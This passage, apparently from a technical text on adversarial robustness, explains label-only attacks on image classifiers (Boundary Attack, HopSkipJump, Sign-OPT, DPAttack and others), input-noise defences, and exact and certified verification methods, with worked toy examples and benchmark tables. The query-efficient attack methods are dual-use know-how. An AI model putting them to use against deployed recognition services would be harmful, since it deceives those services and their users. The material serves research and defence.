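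A linear classifier shows how measurement uncertainty changes the nearest boundary point. For the earlier classifier g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 at (1, 1), the shortest ℓ2 step to the boundary was (0.36, 0.48). If the uncertainties are 0.5 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, and each change is measured in units of its own uncertainty, the shortest step is about (0.93, 0.05), with a length of 1.93 in those units. Almost all of the change is now in x₁, despite its smaller weight, because that measurement is less reliable.

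To test a single classification, Flek and colleagues multiply all the uncertainties by a factor s and look for the value at which the label changes. If the label changes only when s is far above 1, the classification is robust, because the measurement errors would have to be much larger than expected to change it. A change at s = 1 or below is a warning that errors of the expected size could change the label. The test doesn't require knowing the correct label, so it can be used on real detector data. Flek and colleagues designed it for IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole whose analysis uses image networks to recognise tau neutrinos.

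They also tried it on MNIST, with about 200 correctly classified digits and 200 misclassified ones. As s increased, the network's confidence in its original label fell much faster for the misclassified digits. About 80% of the misclassified digits had the correct label after the attack. MNIST has no real measurement errors, so they set each pixel's uncertainty equal to its brightness. A completely black pixel therefore has no uncertainty and effectively can't change, so these distances depend heavily on an assumption that has little to do with how the digits were recorded.

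## Finding the boundary from labels alone

Many image-recognition services return only a label, so an attacker can't see the scores or compute a gradient. A label-only attack, also called a decision-based attack, estimates the distance to the boundary from these labels. Here a query means one image sent and one label returned.

Label-only attacks also help researchers who have the whole network but face a defence that hides its gradients. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradient of the usual loss vanish. The fast gradient sign method failed against the distilled networks, but the label-only attack found perturbations with a median length of about 1.8 on MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.7 and 0.13 on ordinary networks.

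### Bisection

The attacker first needs an image that the model labels differently from the original, however far away it is. Random noise often works for an untargeted attack, and a photograph of the target class often works for a targeted one. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between that image and the original. Bisection finds where by querying the model at the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating.

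In the earlier example of the small network g(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 2, the point (9.4, 3.3) is 10 away from x = (−0.2, 0.5) and has the other label. The first two queries, at distances 5 and 2.5 from x along the line between the points, return the other label. The third, at 1.25, returns the original label, so the crossing is between 1.25 and 2.5. After ten queries the interval runs from 1.367 to 1.377, a width of 10/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.01. The exact crossing is at 1.371. The attacker keeps the outer end, which is known to have the other label, so 1.377 is an upper bound on the minimum perturbation.

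This is already shorter than the 1.5 at which the gradient searches from x got stuck, but only because the line happens to hit the diagonal piece of the boundary. A starting point directly above x would have given 1.5 again. If a line crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the nearest.

### A random walk along the boundary

From the crossing, the attacker has to move along the boundary towards the original image. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, does this by trial and error:

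1. Take a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and query the result.
2. If it is still misclassified, take a small step towards the original and query again.
3. Keep the new image if it is misclassified. Otherwise go back.

The attack adjusts its step sizes according to how often its steps succeed. Next to a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably within one step, so the attack shortens the step. It also shortens the inward step as progress gets harder, and it has converged when that step approaches zero. Ten runs on one image ended at two different perturbations of similar length, so this search has local minima too.

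The Boundary Attack's random walk requires a great deal of computation. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer photograph classifier, it used 1.2 million queries per image. DeepFool needed about 44 forward and backward passes, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 32,000.

### HopSkipJump

A rejected step in the Boundary Attack still reveals something, namely which side of the boundary a nearby image is on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use all of these answers to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. At a boundary point z, they query B copies z + δu_b, where each u_b is a random direction of length 1. Let φ be +1 if a copy has a wrong label and −1 if it has the original one. The estimate is

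v = (1/B) Σ φ(z + δu_b) u_b.

A direction that leads out of the original region counts as it is, and one that leads back in counts in reverse. Every term therefore leans towards the misclassified side, while the sideways parts tend to cancel. In the example, suppose the four copies lie slightly right of, above, left of and below the boundary point (1.116, 0.884). The first two have the other label and the last two the original one, so

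v = ¼[(1, 0) + (0, 1) − (−1, 0) − (0, −1)] = (0.5, 0.5),

which is exactly perpendicular to the diagonal piece.

Round t of HopSkipJump first bisects to reach the boundary, then estimates the normal from 100√t copies. Next it steps along the normal, away from the original region, by the current distance divided by √t, halving the step if the new image isn't misclassified. The next bisection runs along the line from the new image back to the original.

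The step moves away from the original to change the direction of the line back to it, since the distance is shortest where that line meets the boundary at a right angle. In the example, the first step leads to (2.086, 1.853), which is 2.66 from x, but the line from there back to x crosses the boundary at distance 1.241. With exact normals and bisections, the next round gives 1.215, and later ones approach the true minimum of about 1.202. Chen and colleagues prove this kind of convergence for a smooth boundary and exact gradients, though only to a point where the line and the boundary are perpendicular, which may be a local minimum.

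The estimate of the normal works only near the boundary. If z is so far inside a region that all its copies have the same label, φ is constant and v is an average of random directions. With many pixels this happens even at a small distance, because a random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one, and its component along the normal is typically about 1/√d. A copy at distance δ is therefore only about δ/√d nearer to the boundary or farther from it, and the bisection has to be at least that accurate. Making δ large isn't a safe solution, because the boundary may curve. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance divided by d, and stop the bisection at a relative accuracy of 1/d^1.5. This takes more than the ten halvings above, which would be enough to report a distance. A CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries needs an accuracy of one part in 170,000, or 18 halvings,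 and a 224 × 224 colour photograph needs 26 halvings.

They also subtract the average label from each φ, which reduces the random error when most of the copies fall on one side.

### Why more pixels need more queries

Going from 18 halvings to 26 is a small price for an image with 49 times as many entries. The normal is the expensive part, because it has d components and each query returns one of two answers. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the average cosine of the angle between the true normal and an estimate from n copies:

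cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²)).

Here α² is 2/π at the boundary if every label is reliable. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate, and 0 a useless one. With 100 copies, the formula gives a cosine of 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for a 224 × 224 photograph. Reaching 0.5 would take about 1,600 copies for the CIFAR-10 image and 79,000 for the photograph, because the number of copies needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of entries in the image.

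HopSkipJump uses poor estimates and takes many steps. The table gives the median ℓ2 length that Chen and colleagues measured for untargeted perturbations from HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack.

| Test set | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
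| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump had still not converged after 25,000 queries. Targeted attacks were much slower, with a median of 10.95 after 20,000.

Sign-OPT, from 2020, treats the distance to the boundary as a function of the direction from the original image, and searches for the direction with the smallest distance. An earlier version, OPT, ran a bisection for every direction it tried. Sign-OPT instead uses one query to check whether a slightly different direction is better. It moves the current distance in the new direction, and if the image there is misclassified, the boundary is closer that way. It adds up about 200 of these results to estimate how to change the direction. Like HopSkipJump, it gets one sign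 per query, so it has the same trouble with large images.

### Searching a smaller space

An attack can save queries by trying only some of the possible perturbations, such as low-resolution patterns enlarged to the size of the image. QEBA, a 2020 variant of HopSkipJump, draws its random perturbations from such smaller spaces. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, describe three kinds of these spaces, based on spatial transformations, low-frequency components and intrinsic features of images.

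Their own theorem shows what there is to gain. If an attack learns the signs for q random, mutually perpendicular directions, the mean squared cosine between its estimate and the true gradient is

(2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d.

Restricting the search to m dimensions replaces d with m, but the estimate can then capture only the part of the gradient that lies in the smaller space. The restriction improves the estimate if that part makes up more than m/d of the gradient's squared length. Xu and colleagues used patterns of 56 × 56 pixels for images of 299 × 299, so m/d is 9,408/268,203, or 3.5%. This threshold is easy to exceed if the useful perturbations are fairly smooth.

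The drawback is that reaching the nearest boundary point may require a perturbation the search never tries. Suppose an image has two pixels and the attack always changes both by the same amount. For g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 at (1, 1), the shortest such change that reaches the boundary has length 0.606, only slightly more than the unrestricted distance of 0.6. For g(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 4 at the same point, the unrestricted distance is also 0.6, but the effects of equal changes nearly cancel, so the attack needs a change of length 4.24 however many queries it makes.

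In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, the restriction usually helped a lot. The next table gives mean ℓ2 lengths for Inception-v4, a photograph classifier. ARS-OPT is the new attack by Xu and colleagues, which adds momentum to Sign-OPT by estimating the slope slightly ahead, in the direction of its recent steps. The suffix "-S" marks the restricted search. PARS-OPT also uses gradients from two other networks that the attacker can access.

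| Attack | Search space | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | full | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | full | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | full | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| QEBA | smaller | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT-S | smaller | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT | full | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |
| PARS-OPT-S | smaller | 20.52 | 3.45 | 8.33 |

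Momentum seems to matter less here than the search space. ARS-OPT was slightly behind Sign-OPT after 10,000 untargeted queries, and QEBA, which is five years older, beat ARS-OPT-S at every untargeted budget. On a second network, a Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT-S was clearly ahead, at 3.99 against 7.02 after 10,000 queries. But restricting the search space made the untargeted PARS-OPT worse. These lengths are means on larger images, which is partly why they are so much higher than the medians reported by Chen and colleagues.

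### Choosing signs in ℓ∞

Since the shortest ℓ∞ step to a flat boundary changes every entry by the same amount, up or down, an attacker can search over lists of signs instead of all directions. RayS, from 2020, starts with every sign positive and measures the distance to the boundary in that direction. It then tries flipping the signs in each half of the image, then each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip if it shortens the distance. In the small network, the direction (+, +) reaches the boundary when both entries have risen by 0.85. Flipping the first sign increases the distance to 1.5, so RayS would keep the original signs.

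*ADBA* (2024) avoids most of the bisections by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly along either. It queries both directions at the same distance, and if only one of the images is misclassified, the direction of that image is better.

DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), starts from a better guess. It draws a random pattern with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the image, which takes no queries, and takes the signs of that pattern as its starting guess. It then flips each run of equal signs as one unit, so there are between 6,000 and 20,000 units to flip instead of about 150,000 entries. The success rates below are for ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, with each change limited to 0.05.

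| Attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% |

The advantage is large only when very few queries are allowed. It is also smaller on networks trained to resist attacks. Within 1,000 queries, this version of DPAttack fooled one such ImageNet network on 48.5% of images, while ADBA fooled it on 45.0%.

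Liu and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images after 5,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, who measured a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after the same number of queries. At that median, well over half of their images would have counted as successes. The test images differ, but probably not by enough to explain the discrepancy, and the comparison with RayS and ADBA looks more trustworthy. For targeted attacks, *GuidedRay* (2026) uses labels and example images of the target class, but no other networks.

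Consensus-based optimization is another recent method that needs no gradients, but it requires the scores of all classes, not just the label. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) keeps a group of candidate images and moves each towards a weighted average of the group. A candidate with objective value f has weight e^(−αf), so lower values count more. Each candidate also moves randomly, by more if it is far from the average. If only labels were available, all candidates with the original label would count equally, and the average wouldn't show which way to move. The method is also a fixed-budget attack, so it doesn't directly estimate a distance. It did better than comparable methods in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but worst of those tested in targeted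 attacks on ImageNet.

### How close the estimates come to those from gradients

With enough queries, attacks that see only labels can find perturbations nearly as short as those found with gradients. Brendel and colleagues compared their label-only Boundary Attack with two gradient attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, on five networks. The Boundary Attack's median perturbation was 28% longer than that of the better gradient attack on MNIST, 2% shorter on CIFAR-10, and 12% to 24% longer on three ImageNet networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that their label-only attack performed about as well as two gradient attacks, though they tested only 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images.

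With a practical number of queries, the gap is much wider on large images. DeepFool's median in the tests by Brendel and colleagues comes to about 0.11, assuming the photographs were 224 × 224, the usual size for ResNet-50. HopSkipJump's median after 20,000 queries was 0.84. The two figures come from different test images and possibly different versions of the network, so the factor of eight is only a rough guide. Chen and colleagues say that HopSkipJump matches the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but their comparison gives Carlini–Wagner the harder task, because it is targeted and HopSkipJump is not. When both are targeted, HopSkipJump's median is 10.95 after 20,000 queries, compared with 0.96 for Carlini–Wagner.

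### Noise added by the defender

All these searches assume that the same image always gets the same label. A defender can break this assumption by adding a little random noise to every incoming image. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry lowered ordinary accuracy only from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet. They report that such noise defends well against eight query-based attacks, four of them label-only.

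HopSkipJump suffers because the defender's noise makes its copies' labels almost useless for estimating the normal. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1 from the original, the copies typically lie about 0.000006 nearer to the boundary or farther from it. The noise moves them by about 0.01, some 1,700 times as far.

Bisection is also fragile, because one wrong answer discards the half that contains the crossing. If the first query in the earlier example had wrongly returned the original label, the search would have continued between 5 and 10 and ended at about 5.01 instead of 1.377. Input noise rarely causes an error so far from the boundary, but a defender could also falsify labels at random. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced 5% of the labels on MNIST, HopSkipJump's median distance, divided by √d, rose from 0.006 to 0.022, and replacing 10% raised it to 0.036. A bisection for an MNIST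 image takes about 15 queries, and at an error rate of 5% the chance that all 15 answers are right is only 46%. Wrong answers should affect the estimate of the normal less, since by their formula an error rate of 5% raises the number of copies needed by only 23%.

Repeating each query three times and taking a majority vote brought the distances down to 0.007 and 0.013. PopSkipJump, the attack that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed for noisy classifiers, replaces bisection with a statistical search. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, updates its estimate of the curve after each answer, and sends the next query where the answer should be most informative. It uses the estimated noise to calculate how many copies are needed to estimate the normal. It also places the copies much farther out, at about 0.55 of the current distance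 for CIFAR-10, compared with 1/3,072 for HopSkipJump. On classifiers without noise, a larger radius had made little difference to HopSkipJump's results.

PopSkipJump's distance stayed at 0.006 with 5% and 10% of labels replaced, and it used about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump. It also did about as well against noisy inputs, random cropping and two other kinds of randomness as HopSkipJump did against the same networks without them. Byun and colleagues had argued that averaging takes too many queries to be practical for attackers. That depends on how many queries the service allows, and at high noise levels PopSkipJump could need a million for a single image. They had also argued that a network's average output on noisy copies can differ from its output on the clean image, but this matters little because the attacker wants to fool the noisy classifier, not the clean one.

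## Exact distances and proven lower bounds

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. To find the exact distance, we must also rule out every shorter perturbation. This is possible in principle for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and so is the piece of the boundary that belongs to that pattern.

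### Solving every pattern

The small network g(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 2 has two units and therefore four patterns. For each pattern, we need the point nearest to x = (−0.2, 0.5) where g is zero and both units match the pattern. Distances are again in ℓ2.

| First unit | Second unit | g becomes | Nearest boundary point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | (0.65, 1.35) | 1.202 |
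| off | on | x₂ − 2 | (−0.2, 2) | 1.5 |
| on | off | x₁ − 2 | (2, 0) | 2.256 |
| off | off | −2 | none | none |

With both units on, the linear expression equals −1.7 at x and its weight vector has length √2, so the distance to the nearest point where the expression is zero is 1.7/√2 = 1.202. That point is (0.65, 1.35), and both its coordinates are positive, as the pattern requires. With only the first unit on, the linear formula gives (2, 0.5), which doesn't fit the pattern because the second unit is also on there. The nearest boundary point that fits is the corner (2, 0), at distance √(2.2² + 0.5²) = 2.256.

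The minimum perturbation therefore has length 1.202. The gradient searches that started from x stopped at 1.5, which is 25% too large.

Each extra unit can double the number of patterns. A network with 72 units could have 2⁷² patterns, or about 5 × 10²¹, so a practical method has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

### A switch for each unit

Mixed-integer programming lets a solver search over patterns and perturbations together. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others only whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a switch a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities describe its output y exactly:

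y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, and since y ≥ z also holds, y = z. When a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and since y ≥ z, the input z must be zero or negative.

In the example, the attacks have already found a perturbation of length 1.5, so neither coordinate needs to move by more than that. This puts x₁ between −1.7 and 1.3, and the first unit's constraints are

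y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x₁, y₁ ≤ 1.3a₁, y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1.7(1 − a₁).

The second unit gets four similar constraints, and the condition y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2 puts the point on or beyond the boundary. Minimising the distance to x under these constraints gives (0.65, 1.35) with both switches at 1. Such a program can minimise the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance without extra switches. *FormuEvo* (2026) sets out the ℓ1 version for networks with many layers. It requires the target label's score to be at least as high as the original label's, not strictly higher, so that a closest point exists.

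The limits l and u strongly affect the solver's speed. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, gives an encoding that replaces them with one large constant M. Any large enough M is correct, but close limits help the solver discard patterns early and may make a switch unnecessary. If x₁ and x₂ can each change by at most 0.15, the first unit's input stays between −0.35 and −0.05 and the second's between 0.35 and 0.65, so the first unit is always off and the second is always on. Such units are called stable, and only unstable units need switches.

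Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits with interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value each unit can take. They then compute sharper limits only where these could settle whether a unit is stable. They also drop any label that can't have the highest score within the permitted distance. For one MNIST network and a permitted ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, their method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed the limits over all valid images instead of only those within that distance.

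These savings let them verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at a perturbation budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the others. The robustness–perturbation curve is therefore known exactly at that budget.

### One radius after another

Many verifiers check a given radius r instead of minimising the distance. They either return an image within r that has a different label or prove that there is none. Reluplex, published in 2017, works this way. It is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a type that combines logical case-splitting with arithmetic. It treats the network as a set of linear constraints and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when it has to.

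Bisection turns these answers into a distance. In the example, the minimum is between 0 and 1.5, so we start with r = 0.75. The verifier proves that no point within 0.75 has the other label, which raises the lower end to 0.75. The proof succeeds again at 1.125, but at 1.3125 the verifier finds a point with the other label, which lowers the upper end to 1.3125. After 11 radii, the minimum lies between 1.2019 and 1.2026. The label-only attacks also used bisection, but they searched along one line at a time, while the verifier's proofs cover every direction.

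### Why the worst case is hard

Computing the smallest adversarial perturbation is NP-hard. One can see why by turning 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a classifier. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", where each variable is true or false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. No known algorithm does this for all formulas in time polynomial in their length.

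Let each variable be a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, r − p − q) then outputs 1 if the clause "p or q or not r" is false and 0 if it is true. Pixels can also take values in between, so we add a penalty for each pixel x:

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1).

Within the valid range, this penalty is zero only at 0 and 1. Let h be the sum of all the clause units and all the penalties. Then h is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every pixel is black or white and every clause is true.

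Suppose a classifier has h as its margin and the starting image is uniformly grey, with every pixel at 0.5. If the formula has a solution, the image that encodes it is on the boundary, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 from the starting image. If the formula has no solution, there is no boundary within the valid range. A fast method for finding the distance in every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

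This doesn't predict how long a typical network takes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with between 2 and 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them within the time limit. For trained image classifiers, the number of unstable units within the permitted distance is usually a better guide to difficulty.

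### How close attacks come to the true minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check the Carlini–Wagner attack in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They needed a very small network, with three layers of 24 units and about 20,000 weights, which still classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They trained a second version on adversarial examples to make it more robust. For each of ten digits and each of its nine wrong labels, they ran the attack, then bisected between zero and the distance the attack found until the interval was shorter than 0.001.

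Reluplex originally measured distance only in ℓ∞. Adding ℓ1 meant writing each absolute value as |x| = max(0, 2x) − x, which requires one more ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. The table covers only the runs that finished.

| Network | Norm | Runs finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, proven minimum | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
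| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the row with only six runs, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. But in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the perturbation the attack found because, as in the small example, the gradient at x led to the wrong piece of boundary. When Carlini and colleagues began with a small step towards the known minimum, gradient descent found it. Random first steps didn't help much, so the share of starting points that lead to the nearest piece was probably far below the 30% in the example.

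I would not carry the 12% over to other networks, or even to the unfinished runs on this one.

On the ordinary network, the attack's mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 for the runs the solver finished and about 0.078 for those it didn't, so the solver mostly finished the cases with a nearby boundary.

The proven distances also allow a fair test of adversarial training, because no future attack can change the result for the images tested. On the 35 ℓ∞ runs that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of those runs, however, it shortened the minimum distance, by 13% on average.

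*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites a running time of a few hours for Reluplex on one data point, for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. For larger networks, researchers usually settle for a certified radius, a distance within which they can prove that the label doesn't change. This radius is a lower bound on the size of the minimum perturbation.

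### Bounds from the slope

The simplest lower bound uses the Lipschitz constant L of the margin, which is the most the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at x is m(x), the nearest point where it is zero is at least m(x)/L away. The gradient of g is never longer than that of x₁ + x₂, so L = √2, and the bound is 1.5/√2 = 1.061. The true minimum of 1.202 lies between this bound and the 1.5 found by the gradient searches.

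The bound is smaller than the exact distance because g isn't as steep as L allows all the way to the boundary. On the straight line from x to (0.65, 1.35), the first unit stays off for the first 0.283, and g rises only half as fast there as on the rest of the line. In a deep network, the gap between the bound and the exact distance is usually much larger. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives a valid L, but the product is often far too large because the directions of greatest stretch rarely line up from one layer to the next.

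A search along the boundary gives no such guarantee. The closest-flip-point method of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary minimises the distance to x while requiring the top two scores to be equal, so in the example it could stop at the local minimum (−0.2, 2). The distance it finds is another upper bound, even when several algorithms give the same result.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to get a guarantee from a search that takes little compute. Their method computes the gradient once, at x, and follows that direction in a straight line until the margin reaches zero, using bisection or Newton's method to find the crossing. With more than two labels, one version repeats the search for each other label and keeps the shortest distance. A faster version searches only once, using the gradient of the margin.

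If t is the distance to the crossing and d the true distance, they prove that

t/ρ < d ≤ t

for any chosen ρ between √2 and 2, provided that x is close enough to the boundary. The idea is that a smooth boundary looks almost flat from nearby, and the gradient at x points almost straight at it. They recommend ρ ≈ 1.461. In the example t = 1.5, which would put d between 1.027 and 1.5. This happens to be correct, but the theorem assumes a smooth function, and g has kinks.

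The inequality holds only within a certain distance of the boundary. That limit depends on the smallest gradient and the greatest curvature near the boundary, which nobody can readily compute for a deep network. Brau and colleagues estimated this limit from test images, using the distance found by a slow penalty attack in place of the true distance. For ρ ≈ 1.461, the estimate was 0.59 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, while the average distances to the boundary were 1.33 and 0.49. The inequality therefore covers only images that are unusually close to the boundary.

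They then ran four attacks with budgets of t/ρ, which should all have failed within the estimated range. All four failed on MNIST and a set of German traffic signs, but an attack succeeded on one image each in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The result is a useful estimate of the error near the boundary, but not a certified radius.

### Two lines around a ReLU

Linear relaxation gives a real proof at moderate cost by replacing each unstable ReLU with something simpler that contains it. If a unit's input z is between l and u, its output lies between two lines:

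αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). Tjeng and colleagues point out the link with the exact encoding: letting the switch a take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same upper line, along with the lower limits y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z.

Suppose we want to prove that g stays negative within 1 of x. The input to the first unit is then between −1.2 and 0.8, and the input to the second between −0.5 and 1.5. The upper lines are

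max(0, x₁) ≤ 0.4(x₁ + 1.2) and max(0, x₂) ≤ 0.75(x₂ + 0.5).

Their sum is 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 at x. This sum is linear with weights (0.4, 0.75), which have length 0.85, so moving a distance of 1 can add at most 0.85. The sum is then at most 2, and g is at most 0. No point closer than 1 can lie on the boundary, so the certified radius is 1.

This is slightly worse than the Lipschitz bound of 1.061, but relaxation adapts to the image and the radius, which helps in deep networks. A verifier substitutes the lines backward through the layers until it has one linear bound on the margin in terms of the pixels. It uses the upper line where a unit's weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative, and it can adjust each α to tighten the bound. Researchers also use such lines to enclose a whole preimage.

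Relaxation alone can fail to prove a true claim. At a radius of 1.1, the same calculation gives only g ≤ 0.168, which doesn't rule out a label change, although the exact distance does. Tjeng and colleagues call a method with this weakness incomplete. A complete verifier would decide every case given enough time.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes relaxation complete by splitting the problem where the lines are too loose. At a radius of 1.1, we can consider the first unit's two states separately:

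- If it is off, only the second unit contributes. Its output is at most 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6, so g is at most −0.4.
- If it is on, its output is exactly x₁, and only the second unit needs an upper line. The bound becomes g ≤ −0.04.

Both bounds are negative, so one split proves the radius of 1.1. Splitting the second unit as well leaves only exact linear pieces, so the certified radius can rise to the true minimum of 1.202. In a large network, the verifier splits one unit at a time, drops every branch whose bound is negative, and continues with the rest. A few splits may eliminate most of the possible patterns, but otherwise the number of branches grows exponentially and the verifier runs out of time.

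### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a set of permitted inputs, a property to check and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

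Verification of aircraft collision-avoidance networks has become faster since Reluplex. These networks have five inputs, five outputs and 300 units, and verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days. Three tools have since solved all 186 problems in a set based on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem.

The image problems varied much more. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN.

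| Classifier | Parameters | Input values | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network had the best result, but some of its verification problems allowed changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most units stable. The transformers were tiny by current standards but harder to verify, because they contain operations that are harder to bound with linear functions than a ReLU. These percentages understate what a verifier would achieve on ordinary test images, since the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude images that a simple relaxation could already verify.

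Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That would be a remarkable result, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose faulty verifiers, because its creators had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so I

 would want a second tool to confirm its proofs.

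A separate test used six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Their creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. The table shows the results for three of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, which differ in width or in the ℓ∞ budget. The true accuracy at the stated budget must lie between the proven accuracy and the sum of the proven and undecided shares.

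| Classifier | Budget | Proven | Undecided | Range for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |

At 2/255, the ranges overlap too much to tell which of the first two classifiers is more robust. The wide one has the lower proven accuracy, but this may only mean that it is harder to verify. For the competition, the creator chose 60 of these problems, mostly slow or unsolved ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38.

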